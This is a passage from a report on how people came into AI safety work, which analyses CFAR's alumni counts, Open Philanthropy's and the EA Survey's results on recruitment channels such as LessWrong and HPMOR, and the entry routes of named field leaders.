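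Most of the 159 were not doing AI safety research. Thirty-two counted mainly because of their donations, which meant giving at least $5,000 or planning to give away 5% of their income. Another 28 had taken concrete steps towards a technical career in AI safety but had no job or track record yet. Fifteen had worked at or with MIRI, and 19 with other organisations, including DeepMind, OpenAI, GiveWell and 80,000 Hours. So at most 34 of the 894 (under 4%) counted mainly for work at or with such organisations, some of which had little to do with AI.

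The total could easily be too low. About half the alumni didn't answer the survey, and CFAR scored about a quarter of those who did as "no" only because they hadn't given enough detail. It could also be too high, because CFAR's staff were judging their own organization's effect and questioning people who mostly liked them. CFAR recognized this problem, so in interviews it asked people what "counterfactual you", who had never come to a workshop, would be doing. People could then say that this other self would also be doing valuable things without seeming ungrateful to CFAR.

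CFAR approached 29 of its highest-impact alumni for interviews and completed 22 profiles. Five of the other seven dropped out because CFAR didn't seem to have affected their path much. This was a sensible way to learn how CFAR helps people, but the profiles can't show how often it does.

The answers to the counterfactual question are more useful than the total. A simple count would credit CFAR with two MIRI researchers, LaVictoire and Taylor. LaVictoire estimated that CFAR raised his chance of working at MIRI by 30 percentage points, and Taylor estimated that it raised hers by 10 to 50. Together that makes 0.4 to 0.8 of a researcher, plus whatever MIRI gained by getting them sooner. These are guesses people made about themselves, but they are probably more accurate than a count of two.

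CFAR's comparison between its programmes has a similar weakness. Its staff rated how much each person improved, and by those ratings programmes with an AI focus, such as the summer fellows, produced about 3.3 times as much improvement per participant as ordinary workshops. But these programmes admitted people who already cared about AI. Among CFAR's alumni in general, 32% of those with previous ties to effective altruists or rationalists made the list of 159, compared with 14% of those without. The summer programme might have been better at turning people into researchers, or at finding people who were about to become researchers anyway. Garrabrant and Fallenstein had both worked on MIRI's problems beforehand, which suggests that the programme's results came at least partly from finding such people.

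CFAR's funders also cared about the answer. When Open Philanthropy recommended $1,035,000 for CFAR in 2016 (*Center for Applied Rationality General Support*), it was mainly interested in how the workshops brought people into effective altruism or strengthened their ties with it. For the next grant, in 2018, it said it would judge CFAR mainly on evidence that its programmes had improved people's careers. Some of the witnesses also had ties to CFAR. Tegmark called it "instrumental in the birth" of the Future of Life Institute, which in 2015 had recommended a grant of $111,757 to CFAR for a workshop for AI students. None of this means anyone was dishonest. The individual cases are fairly credible because they give names, dates and often the person's own doubts, and Krakovna's and Garrabrant's match other sources. But the total of 159 rests on private judgements that nobody outside CFAR can check.

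CFAR also acknowledged that its method would tend to miss people who had ended up doing less good because of CFAR's influence. The results also depend on when the count is made. In CFAR's January 2017 case studies, Taylor was leading one of MIRI's two research agendas and credited CFAR with making her 15–20% more productive. Before the end of that year, she had left MIRI and had her psychotic break.

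## What surveys say about which channels mattered

CFAR surveyed only people who had attended its own programmes, so its figures can't show whether a workshop did more for people than a blog or a book. Open Philanthropy, which had funded MIRI, CFAR and SPARC, wanted a wider comparison. Between September and November 2020 it asked about 200 people what had most helped them to do good. Eli Rose, who ran the survey with Claire Zabel, wrote that the aim was to make better-informed grants.

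### Whom Open Philanthropy asked

For this survey, Rose and Zabel wanted people who worked, or might work, on the problems that Open Philanthropy thought most important for the very long-term future, mainly AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism and neighbouring communities. They asked well-connected advisers in each field for names, and people could not sign up themselves. As a rough test, an adviser had to be willing to spend at least a few hours a year helping the person, and to give up a $150,000 donation to the adviser's second-favourite organisation if that would stop someone from magically barring the person from the field. Some advisers worked for organisations that the survey covered, so they may have known those organisations' alumni best.

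Open Philanthropy invited 242 people to take the survey, offered $200 for a completed form and received 217 answers. That response rate, about 90%, is high for a form that took around three hours. The 25 people who didn't answer could hardly have changed the results much, but the choice of advisers who recommended people to survey could have, since an adviser who meets people mostly through university groups will recommend people who came through them.

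Open Philanthropy found that 44% of the respondents had been undergraduates at one of fifteen top-ranked universities, compared with about 15% in a 2019 survey of effective altruists in general. Two in five had a doctorate or were working on one.

### Four measures of influence

The form began with open questions. Respondents briefly explained how they had come to their work, then listed anything since the age of eleven that had made them likely to do more good than people who started out in a similar position, such as their siblings or classmates. From everything they had written, they chose the four most important factors.

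Respondents then saw, for the first time, a list of 34 "influences": organisations, writings and places to meet (online or in person), all connected with effective altruism or the communities around it. They rated each one and finally picked the three that had helped them most. Open Philanthropy calculated four measures from all their answers.

| Measure | What it counts | Did respondents see the list first? |
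|---|---|---|
| Top factors | How often people put something among the four most important factors in their lives | No |
| Mentions | How many people brought something up anywhere in their answers to the open questions | No |
| Impact points | How much each of the 34 influences had helped or hindered people | Yes |
| Top influences | How often people put something among the three most helpful of the 34 | Yes |

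An influence earned 1 impact point from each person it had "slightly helped", 3 from each it had "helped" and 10 from each it had "helped a lot". It lost the same number of points for equivalent degrees of hindrance. To keep people from being too generous, respondents were told to choose "helped a lot" no more than three times. They could tick two answers for the same influence, and Rose took the average. Someone who said that a group had both "slightly hindered" and "helped" them gave it (−1 + 3)/2 = 1 point.

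Open Philanthropy also cared about who had been helped, so it gave every respondent a weight, which was its best guess at how much good their career would do. Someone with a weight of 50 counted for as much as five people with a weight of 10. If $w_r$ is the weight of respondent $r$, and $p_{r,i}$ is the number of points they gave to influence $i$, then that influence's share of the weighted points is

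$$S_i = \frac{\sum_r w_r \, p_{r,i}}{\sum_j \sum_r w_r \, p_{r,j}}$$

The top of the fraction adds up the points for one influence, and the bottom adds up the points for all of them.

Suppose there are only two respondents and two influences. Ana, whose weight is 50, says that Yudkowsky's writing helped her a lot (10 points) and has mixed feelings about CFAR (1 point). Ben, whose weight is 10, says that Yudkowsky's writing hindered him (−3) and CFAR helped him a lot (10). Without weights, Yudkowsky's writing gets 7 points and CFAR gets 11, so CFAR gets 61% of the total. With weights, Yudkowsky's writing gets 500 − 30 = 470 and CFAR gets 50 + 100 = 150, so Yudkowsky's writing gets 76% of the total.

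Something like this happened to OpenAI, which scored much higher with weights than without them because its employees tended to have high weights and to say that OpenAI had helped them.

A handful of advisers set the weights. One of them weighted all 217 people, including many they didn't know, and the others changed the numbers where they disagreed. People who had worked on these problems for longer tended to get higher weights, because they'd had more time to do something impressive. Rose admitted that ranking careers this way "felt weird and risky". Leaving out the roughly 30% of respondents with the lowest weights, who were mostly the people the advisers knew least about, hardly changed the main results.

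### Yudkowsky's writing, LessWrong and CFAR

Seven influences did well on most of the measures. Four were institutions or groups: 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and local and university effective altruism groups. The other three were the writings of the philosopher Peter Singer, whose arguments about the duty to help the poor inspired much of effective altruism; of Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), on the dangers of advanced AI; and of Yudkowsky. CFAR, LessWrong and OpenAI formed a second group, which scored as well on some measures and much worse on others.

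Yudkowsky's free online essays and stories ranked about as high as organisations with staff and budgets. But the ranking combines all his works into a single item, so it can't show whether people were crediting the Sequences or HPMOR.

The survey also makes LessWrong look less important than it was, because Open Philanthropy asked respondents not to credit the site for anything they had got from Yudkowsky's own writing. It also listed LessWrong before 2017 and LessWrong since 2017 as separate influences, and combined them only when sorting the results into groups. Anyone who read the Sequences on the site, as Soares did, would have given most of the credit to Yudkowsky. LessWrong's place in the second group therefore reflects what people thought the forum had added to the essays, which is quite a good result given how many of them must have read the essays there.

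Fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents, or about 8%, named CFAR among their top four factors, which was enough for fourth place on that measure before weighting. Answers varied so much that even the most common ones got few votes, so a few more CFAR alumni in the sample could have changed the order.

When someone named the MIRI Summer Fellows Program or AI Risk for Computer Scientists, which CFAR and MIRI ran together, Rose gave each organisation half the credit, as Anna Salamon had recommended.

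Open Philanthropy published only the ten highest scores on each measure, and rounded them. It worried that readers would think worse of the low scorers than the evidence justified. As a result, outsiders can't check how far below the top ten the other influences scored.

### Who got the credit

Of the credit that respondents gave to the 34 influences, 60–70% went to organisations, 20–30% to written works, and 10–20% to groups and forums. This split is not much help in comparing the early channels, which fall into all three categories. CFAR is an organisation, the Sequences and HPMOR are written works, and a LessWrong meetup is a group.

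It also adds together quite different kinds of help. OpenAI got credit largely for helping people enter the profession by employing them, while a book might get credit for a first exposure or for changing someone's mind. A person who has worked somewhere for three years naturally sees that employer as important, but they may never have applied for the job without the book. They could honestly answer Open Philanthropy's question by giving the job ten points and the book three, but those scores wouldn't show which of the two they could have done without.

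When Rose counted direct contact with particular people as a separate category, the shares became roughly 40% for organisations, 30% for individuals, 15% for written works and 10% for groups and forums. These figures are less certain because they come only from the top factors, but they fit the individual cases well. For example, Fallenstein recommended Soares to MIRI at an organisation's workshop, so in a survey Soares could reasonably have credited either Fallenstein or the organisation.

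Before the survey, Rose and Zabel had thought that a few efforts might have had more than 100 times as much effect as the others. They found that the highest-scoring influences got only about 40 times as many impact points as the lowest-scoring, and none got more than 10% of the total. However, the scoring made extreme results unlikely. If a workshop was responsible for somebody's entire career, that person could award it at most 10 points, only ten times what they would give a blog that had helped slightly. The top factors and top influences have no such scale, but each person's choice counts as one vote however much it mattered. If the largest effects are concentrated in a few people, as they probably are with research workshops, none of the four measures would show it properly.

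### What a list does to people's answers

Respondents' answers changed once they had seen the list. Local and university groups ranked first or joint first on measures from the open questions, but fourth or seventh on measures from the list. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second when respondents saw its name, but 13th or 15th when they had to name it unprompted. It advised readers to mostly ignore its own ranking, because it ran the survey and respondents may have been crediting it for other things on the list that it funded.

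Rose looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about 20% had given inconsistent answers. They had named one organisation, work or forum among the four most important factors in their lives, but left it out of their three top influences and picked another that had not been among the four. Rose suspected that people who are asked whether an organisation helped them sometimes answer the easier question of whether they like it.

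The open questions have the opposite fault, because people forget things. Soares's 2014 account left out HPMOR, which he had written about some six months earlier. A list that included Yudkowsky's works might have reminded him. Rose recommended giving all four measures about equal weight, which is sensible if the faults of each are unknown, but doesn't make the faults cancel out.

The sample may also make the influences look more benign than they were, because it consists almost entirely of people who stayed. Someone who read the Sequences, found the community off-putting and chose another career would not have been invited. Even so, respondents felt more negatively about the ten influences that Rose classed as rationalist than about the others, and more often said that those influences had hindered them. Some rationalist organisations and writings still scored highly. Harm was rare, and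 negative answers made up less than 10% of the points for all but a few of the 34 influences. But if some of the people who stayed disliked the rationalist influences, others probably disliked them enough to leave.

### First contact

Rose also read each person's account of how they first came across effective altruism "or EA-adjacent ideas", which included rationalist thinking about improving the world and Bostrom's work on existential risk. This first contact was not always with the argument that AI could be catastrophic, which is what first exposure meant for Soares and Nanda. A student who learned about malaria nets in 2012 and about AI risk in 2016 would have had her first contact in 2012.

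Open Philanthropy reported that a friend, partner, relative or other personal contact played some part in 79 of the 217 cases (36%) and was central in about 26%. No single person introduced more than two respondents, so losing any one recruiter would not have changed the overall pattern.

The gap between the two figures matters for HPMOR. If a friend mentioned HPMOR in passing, and you read it all and ended up spending your evenings on LessWrong, Rose credited HPMOR and not the friend. This seems fair, because any friend could have made the suggestion but no other story would have had the same effect. Still, written channels often depended on word of mouth. The hypothetical Clara, who read HPMOR on her flatmate's recommendation, would count both among the 79 and as one of HPMOR's successes.

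LessWrong and HPMOR introduced a somewhat larger share of these respondents than of effective altruists who answered a much bigger open survey that year. This is mild evidence that people who came through the rationalist community were more likely to end up in careers that Open Philanthropy's advisers valued, but the difference might also reflect the advisers' friendships.

The median respondent was 20 at first contact, and 27% were 18 or younger. When Rose asked what age would have been best for them, the average answer was 16. People who like where they ended up may well wish they had started sooner, but they can't know whether they would have been as receptive at school.

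### The wrong years for the early channels

Respondents had first come across these ideas in 2015, on average, and Rose thought that most of the influences they reported dated from 2015 to 2018. This focus on recent years was partly deliberate, because Open Philanthropy wanted to know which programmes were working at the time. It looked for people whose prospects, in its advisers' opinion, had improved a lot since mid-2017, which usually excluded anyone who had become established earlier. By mid-2017, for example, Soares had been running MIRI for two years, and Krakovna had co-founded an institute and joined DeepMind. If the best-known recruits of 2009–2013 were mostly missing, the survey would understate the influence of the blogs and workshops that brought them in.

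It is also the worst period for LessWrong, which was least active in 2016–17. A survey of the people who came in around 2010 would probably have ranked the site higher. CFAR ran regular workshops throughout, so the dates are unlikely to have lowered its ranking as much.

Yudkowsky had finished most of the Sequences by 2009 and HPMOR in March 2015. His work's place in the top group is more impressive because the people who put it there mostly arrived afterwards. The comment threads had long since gone quiet, so neither the novelty of the essays nor the chance to argue with their author can explain the result. Some of these readers may have picked up the habit of crediting Yudkowsky from colleagues who admired him. Still, this is the best survey evidence that the writing could recruit people without the community that had grown up around it.

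### The 2023 survey

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) ran a similar survey in 2023. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a Multiplier staff member, gives the results for one question, in which 329 people named the four things that had most influenced their careers, without a list to choose from. Respondents included employees of AI companies, staff of AI safety and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers.

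| Influence | People naming it (of 329) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |
| ESPR | 7 | 2% |

Respondents mentioned Yudkowsky's writing more than twice as often as that of any other author, including MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism. Alexander, a psychiatrist, wrote popular essays on LessWrong before starting his own blog in 2013. ESPR is a European summer programme for teenagers modelled on SPARC. CFAR is not among the common answers, which include programmes named by as few as five people.

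Most of the effects reported in this survey date from 2020 to 2022, so many respondents would have been at school when HPMOR began. By 2020 they could also join a university group, attend a large conference or take a course on AI safety, options that had barely existed in 2013. Yudkowsky's writing still ranked fourth in their unprompted answers, so its influence did not depend on a lack of alternatives.

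The table probably exaggerates the role of Coefficient Giving's own grantees. Coefficient Giving found respondents partly through organisations that recruit people into the field. Respondents also knew who was asking, which may have brought the programmes it funded to mind. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that its team was funding. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports this as over 60% of "several hundred people in the field" citing a specific field-building project. But the sample was not a cross-section of the field, and 80,000 Hours was itself the second most common answer.

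### LessWrong's shrinking share

Far more people have answered the Effective Altruism Survey, which is open to anyone and is now run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. In the first survey, in 2014, 39.1% of respondents said they had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, more than through any other source. By 2024 that share had fallen below 10%, and the most common answers were a personal contact (17.9%) and 80,000 Hours (15.8%).

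The 2014 figure for LessWrong was probably too high. The organisers had posted the survey on LessWrong and in Facebook groups and asked group leaders to email it to their members. Someone involved warned that it had probably reached too many LessWrong readers and too few people who mainly went to meetups. Others pointed out that most respondents had come from somewhere other than LessWrong. LessWrong's lead may have been smaller than it looked, but the site was certainly a major source.

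LessWrong's share has fallen steadily since. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* received 1,912 answers to the question, and LessWrong's share was between one and two percentage points lower than the year before. In *EA Survey 2022*, Sleegers and Moss also found that people who had got involved more recently were less likely to have come from LessWrong. This comparison misses people who joined early and later lost interest. If LessWrong's recruits were more likely to stay than others, LessWrong would look more important in the early years than it really was.

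LessWrong's share can also fall while the number of people it brings in stays the same. Suppose it introduces 50 people to effective altruism every year. If the number who come from elsewhere each year grows from 75 to 950 over ten years, LessWrong's share drops from 40% to 5%. Effective altruism grew a great deal in this period, and 80,000 Hours was spending money on advertising. Some of the decline in LessWrong's share must be due to more people coming from elsewhere, but we can't tell how much from the percentages alone.

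Results also depend on who hears about the survey. In 2020 a quarter of respondents had followed a link from 80,000 Hours. When Rethink Priorities left them out, the share who had first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours fell from 12.8% to around 8%. That correction goes too far, since people who discovered effective altruism that way would naturally hear about the survey there too. In 2024 Alexander's blog, by then called Astral Codex Ten, had introduced 8.4% of respondents to effective altruism, or 4.6% without those who came to the survey from the blog. One reader of the 2022 results suspected that LessWrong's users had come to think less of effective altruism and so spent less time in the places that advertised the survey. If so, LessWrong's share would fall even if it were still bringing people into AI safety.

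Respondents could also select any number of things that had been important in getting them involved. The share selecting LessWrong fell from 44.1% in 2014 to about 20% in 2017, then stopped falling. So although fewer and fewer people first heard of effective altruism on LessWrong, about a fifth still considered the site important. Many of them must have found it after hearing of effective altruism from a friend or an adviser. The site seems to have changed from a place where people were introduced to these ideas to one where they took them further. In 2024, 23.7% of men and 11.3% of women called LessWrong important.

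HPMOR is harder to track because the survey has never listed it as an answer. In 2022, it ranked third among the books people named as their introduction to effective altruism, after Singer's books and MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*. In 2024, five of the 111 respondents who named a book (4.5%) named HPMOR. That count is too low, because other people who were introduced through the story ticked LessWrong and mentioned HPMOR in the comments.

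These surveys cover effective altruists and mostly measure how people came to effective altruism. Many respondents work on global poverty or animal welfare, or just give to charity. Earlier analysis by Rethink Priorities suggested that about 60% of those who put the long-term future first had previously put another cause first. Whatever introduced them to effective altruism may have had nothing to do with AI. People who went straight from LessWrong to MIRI, as Soares did, might not think of themselves as effective altruists or take the survey. Open Philanthropy's two surveys came closer to measuring how people entered AI safety, but they too mixed AI safety researchers with people working on biosecurity and community-building.

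### Asking AI safety researchers

For *How to become an AI safety researcher*, an interviewer working with Nonlinear talked to eleven researchers about their careers. All of them at least knew about effective altruism or the rationalists, and most were active in one or both communities. When asked what reading had helped them decide to work on AI safety, three mentioned *Superintelligence* and three mentioned 80,000 Hours.

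At least four of the eleven had been through an early channel or a direct successor to one. Justin Shovelain was reading SL4 in about 2003 and later joined the Singularity Institute's fellows programme. John Wentworth and William Saunders both attended the MIRI Summer Fellows Program. Alex Turner read HPMOR at college in 2016, but *Superintelligence* convinced him a year later that AI safety was a big problem. If asked only what changed his mind, Turner would have left out HPMOR.

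Four out of eleven is not a reliable estimate, because the interviewer didn't pick these people at random and warned about survivorship bias, since the interviews left out everyone who had tried to enter the field and failed. The sample is also too small for a percentage to mean much. With the same channels and a different eleven researchers, the count could easily have been two or seven.

Training programmes would be well placed to ask newcomers what brought them in, because they meet them soon afterwards. AI Safety Field-Building Hub published an analysis of surveys by two such organisations, AI Safety Support (in early 2021) and AGI Safety Fundamentals, which runs a course. The results cover what people needed and what they planned to do next, but not who had read HPMOR. Academics wanted reading lists and project ideas, while people in industry were more interested in jobs and internships.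 Most of the 61 people from the course planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship.

In the same analysis, only 39% of the nearly 100 AI researchers Vael Gates interviewed had heard of AI alignment. If most people in AI had never come across the subject, it is not surprising that the eleven researchers who took it up knew the two communities that talked about it most. But some of them will have got to know the communities only after becoming interested. Gates, who was also one of the eleven, had gone to Berkeley to study neuroscience. An interest in computer models of the mind led Gates to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and only there to effective altruism, the rationalists and AI safety.

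## Tracing today's AI safety leaders back to their first contact

Nanda's story shows that HPMOR could start someone on the way to running a team at Google DeepMind, but not how many other team leaders got there without it. Finding that out requires starting with the people who lead the field now, whoever they are, and looking for their earliest documented contact with AI safety.

The sample covers twelve independent organisations and university centres, plus the safety teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Leaders are current heads or founders, and the test for a documented route is the same as before. "Not documented" doesn't mean that the person entered the field some other way. Some of these people may have told the story on a podcast, and most could probably describe their route if asked.

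### What official biographies leave out

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research group Redwood Research, is easy to trace back to LessWrong. In Shlegeris and Greenblatt's *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, he remembers being "a child reading lesswrong.com in the dark days of 2010 or whatever". He also remembers feeling at the time that the future would be very good if AI didn't kill everyone, so he already knew the argument that it might. According to Redwood Research's *Buck Shlegeris*, he worked at MIRI before joining Redwood in 2021.

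Most leaders have only an official biography, which tends to start with their first impressive job. MIRI's *Our Team* lists Malo Bourgon, now the chief executive, as joining in 2012, shortly after a master's degree in engineering at the University of Guelph in Canada. Very few engineering graduates had heard of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, so LessWrong is the obvious guess for how he found it, though this is unconfirmed.

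Beth Barnes founded METR, which tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. METR's *Beth Barnes* begins with her work at DeepMind and OpenAI, but CSER's *Beth Barnes* goes back to Future of Sentience, a student society she founded while studying computer science at Cambridge. The society was about improving the long-run future, so she cared about something close to AI safety before she had a job in it. Her interest could have come from an essay, a lecture, a friend or CSER itself, which Tallinn had helped to found. According to METR's *Chris Painter*, METR's president came from the US Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, so he may have reached AI safety through national security. *Meet the people behind FAR.AI* lists Adam Gleave and Karl Berzins as co-founders of that research organisation but doesn't explain how either of them got interested.

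Paul Christiano and Jan Leike are harder to classify. Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, attended the Singularity Institute's workshop in November 2012, and Leike, who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, attended one of MIRI's introductory workshops in 2015. But people rarely got into a research workshop without already knowing what it was about, so both had probably encountered the argument for AI safety somewhere else first. The table therefore marks both entries "attendance only".

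Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, came from academic AI. In 1995, five years before SL4 existed, the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig already included a section on what would happen if AI succeeded.

| Body | Leader or founder | First documented contact | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Nate Soares, president; Malo Bourgon, chief executive | Soares: rationalist channel; Bourgon: not documented | Soares's 2013 introduction; MIRI |
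| Redwood Research | Buck Shlegeris, chief executive | Rationalist channel (LessWrong, about 2010) | Shlegeris and Greenblatt |
| METR | Beth Barnes, founder and chief executive | Not documented | METR; CSER |
| Alignment Research Center | Paul Christiano, founder | Rationalist channel (2012 workshop), attendance only | MIRI's workshop report |
| Apollo Research (tests models for deception) | Marius Hobbhahn, co-founder | Not documented | None |
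| Center for AI Safety | Dan Hendrycks, co-founder | Not documented | None |
| FAR.AI | Adam Gleave and Karl Berzins, co-founders | Not documented | *Meet the people behind FAR.AI* |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | Stuart Russell, founder | Other route (academic AI) | His 1995 textbook |
| AI Futures Project (forecasts AI progress) | Daniel Kokotajlo, founder | Not documented | None |
| AI Impacts | Katja Grace, co-founder | Not documented | None |
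| Future of Life Institute | Victoria Krakovna and Jaan Tallinn, co-founders | Rationalist channel (minicamp; Overcoming Bias) | Their own accounts |
| MATS (trains new researchers) | Ryan Kidd, co-director | Not documented | None |
| Anthropic safety teams | Jan Leike, alignment | Rationalist channel (2015 workshop), attendance only | MIRI's account of the workshops |
| OpenAI safety teams | Several heads since Leike left | Not documented | None |
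| Google DeepMind safety teams | Neel Nanda, interpretability | Rationalist channel (HPMOR, about 2013) | His 80,000 Hours interview |

### How far the table can be trusted

Four of the fifteen organizations have a leader or founder who traces their own path into AI safety to an early channel. For two more, the table records only that a leader or founder attended a workshop. One has a documented route from elsewhere, and the table has no evidence for the other eight. The share with a leader or founder who came through an early channel is therefore at least 27%. It could be as high as 93% (fourteen of fifteen) if both workshop cases were confirmed and all eight unknown cases also led back to early channels. The table can establish little beyond this wide range.

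Six of the seven bodies with a documented answer (86%) trace back to an early channel, but the other eight probably wouldn't split the same way. LessWrong's welcome threads invited newcomers to tell their stories, while a professor who started worrying after a conversation at a conference had no such thread. Nobody knows how much more likely people from the early channels were to leave an account, but if they were three times as likely as others, a ratio of six to one among the documented cases would correspond to about two to one among all of them, or 67%.

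The pattern also depends on who is chosen to represent each organization. Bourgon, not Soares, runs MIRI, and neither Krakovna nor Tallinn runs the Future of Life Institute. Nanda leads one of several safety teams at Google DeepMind, and he is in the table partly because he has described how he entered the field. If the table listed only the current chief executives of the twelve independent organizations, Shlegeris would be the only one whose own account leads back to an early channel. A different choice of people could therefore support the claim that rationalist blogs built the field or the claim that they hardly mattered.

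The count is also limited because it records only first contact. Three routes that began elsewhere show how much of what happened afterwards this can leave out.

### David Krueger: alone, then to Montreal

David Krueger, now a professor of machine learning, says that as far as he knows, he was the second person to go into AI largely because he feared human extinction. The claim is hard to check, but he was certainly early.

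When Krueger started at Reed College in Oregon in 2007, he thought AI was science fiction. He soon met a fan of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who predicted that people would merge with their machines, and the fan convinced him that the creation of AI would be the most important event in human history. Krueger took every related course he could find, though Reed didn't yet have a computer science department. He was excited to hear about machine learning, then disappointed, because it looked to him like statistics under another name. In the summer of 2009, while he was doing neuroscience research in Houston, a professor gave a five-minute talk on neural networks, which struck him as a perfect middle way between modelling every detail of a neuron and ignoring neurons. But the professor ended by repeating the conventional view that they didn't work. Krueger concluded that nobody had any idea how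 to build a real AI, and that it was probably at least a century away.

His worry came more from thinking about society than about machines. Economists had predicted a fifteen-hour working week, but people instead competed for status and kept building things nobody wanted, such as nuclear arsenals. He thought the same competition could drive people to gradually replace themselves with AI. He knew that people in "obscure corners of the internet" were making similar arguments, and he thought they were pretty good. He was never quite convinced that a superintelligent machine would necessarily want to take over, but he could see how reckless or careless people might build one that did.

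He doesn't name those corners. If LessWrong was one of them, he got part of the argument from an early channel, and a strict historian might count him among the people reached that way. But he already had his own version of the argument, and nothing he read online changed his plans.

A free online course led Krueger to deep learning in late 2012. He was getting over a heartbreak with beer and television, and had more or less given up on becoming a professional musician. He had signed up for about a dozen courses in different subjects and settled on Geoffrey Hinton's course on neural networks, without knowing who Hinton was. Hinton's group at Toronto had just won the main image recognition competition by a huge margin. Krueger also saw a network write text one letter at a time, which rambled but included plausible made-up words. His estimate of when real AI would arrive dropped from a century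 to a couple of decades. He hadn't known what subject to study, but in one afternoon he became sure that he had to join a deep learning group.

Soares began reading the Sequences in those same months. An argument about goals and intelligence persuaded him, whereas Krueger already accepted that AI would be dangerous but needed convincing that it was coming.

Krueger began a master's degree at the University of Montreal in 2013. He expected that the experts either had good reasons not to worry, were looking forward to AI replacing people, or hadn't thought about it. A few were looking forward to it, but most hadn't thought about it. Over drinks, a labmate asked what everyone thought would happen after superhuman AI. Krueger said it would "eat the earth" and that things were hard to predict after that. His colleagues looked at him as if he were crazy.

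### Yoshua Bengio: the professor who disagreed

Yoshua Bengio was one of Krueger's supervisors in Montreal and already one of the leading figures in deep learning. In 2014 Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, and newspapers ran simplified versions of its argument that annoyed almost every AI researcher Krueger knew. Bengio went on Radio-Canada to play the danger down. Then he posted the interview to his group's mailing list, along with an article criticising the Future of Life Institute's open letter on AI research. He thought the people raising the alarm had read too much science fiction.

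Krueger answered that he agreed more with the alarmists. The thread had 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Krueger remembers Bengio arguing in person that whales have bigger brains than people but aren't superintelligent. So Bengio had met the argument by early 2015 and had thought about it enough to argue back, but he was not persuaded. In 2023 he signed a public statement, initiated by Krueger, that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI.

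That makes about eight years from first exposure to conviction. The account of the early part comes from Krueger, who was on the other side of the argument, but the emails date from the time. He also describes a wider change among academics. Around 2020, language models such as GPT-3 could plainly do useful things, but only specialists could get them to do so, which made getting a model to do what its user wanted a practical problem with commercial value. Many researchers took up alignment for that reason and still thought extinction was a silly worry. From 2021, and more so in 2022, professors who had been in AI as long as Krueger or longer began asking him what they should do about it. The argument had changed little since 2015, but AI systems had become far more capable.

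Bengio's first contact would be classed as "academic AI", but the letter that set off the Montreal thread came from an institute that Krakovna and Tallinn had co-founded. Krueger defended the letter's research priorities by quoting their passage on "corrigible" systems, which let people correct them or switch them off. He cited *Corrigibility*, a paper with Soares as its primary author, for the claim that nobody had yet solved this. He also recommended a set of interviews with AI researchers that he had recently found on LessWrong's wiki. Although the early channels hadn't recruited Krueger or Bengio, they had supplied much of what the two were arguing about.

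### Effective altruism and the fellowships

*Superintelligence* convinced some researchers, such as Alex Turner. Effective altruism has built its own route into AI safety, which is very different from Soares's.

In spring 2026, a former organiser of an effective altruism community described moving into AI safety fieldbuilding, which means recruiting, training and advising people who might work on the problem. Running a community had seemed like suitable preparation, but the job also required a network of contacts and knowledge of AI safety organisations and their strategies, which a reading group could not supply. A place on the fieldbuilding track of the Astra Fellowship made the move possible by bringing the organiser to the San Francisco Bay Area and providing a mentor and six months to learn full time. After four months, the organiser was publishing a survey of the field's hiring needs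 while still acknowledging gaps in their own knowledge.

In this case the movement provided the motive, and the way into the profession was a competitive application to a programme. Muehlhauser also went from newcomer to fellow, but in 2011 the fellows programme was run by the same few people who had written the essays. By 2026 a person could go from newcomer to fellow without dealing with any of them.

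### Who left, and who changed sides

This report has followed the entry of ten people whose later positions are known: Soares, Fallenstein, Muehlhauser, Taylor, Kosoy, Dai, Worley, Tallinn, Krakovna and Nanda. Only Worley seems to have stopped working on AI safety, after running out of ideas. Muehlhauser and Taylor left MIRI but continued elsewhere. Judging by their accounts, none of the ten came to reject the argument that brought them in.

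Whether any of them changed sides depends on what one counts as switching. Soares made his name with technical research and still thinks AI is dangerous, but he has changed his approach. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, he and Yudkowsky both believe that humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence. They would rather people stopped building powerful AI for long enough to make themselves smarter, perhaps by copying human minds into computers, and left the problem to those successors. On that view, three of the ten would have changed sides, because Krakovna and Nanda work for a company that is building the AI Soares wants to prevent, and Tallinn has invested in two such companies. Someone who thinks safety researchers are most useful inside the companies would count none.

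MIRI has kept fewer of its recruits. Of the six people who attended its 2013 workshops and later worked there or accepted a job, at least three are no longer there. MIRI's *Team* page lists Soares and Fallenstein but not Bárász, Critch or Demski. People who leave MIRI don't necessarily leave the field, however, and MIRI cut back its mathematical research in 2024.

A departure rate of one in ten is suspiciously low for any line of work. People who lost interest rarely left accounts, so the figure gives some indication of how committed the well-known recruits were but almost no information about what happened to everyone else.

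### Fifteen leaders in a field of about 1,100

A 2025 estimate, made by listing organisations, put the field at 604 full-time staff in technical AI safety and 500 in other work, such as policy research and campaigning. The same method gave 300 and 100 in 2022. The first version of the 2025 list had 620 and 489, before readers pointed out mistakes such as a duplicate entry.

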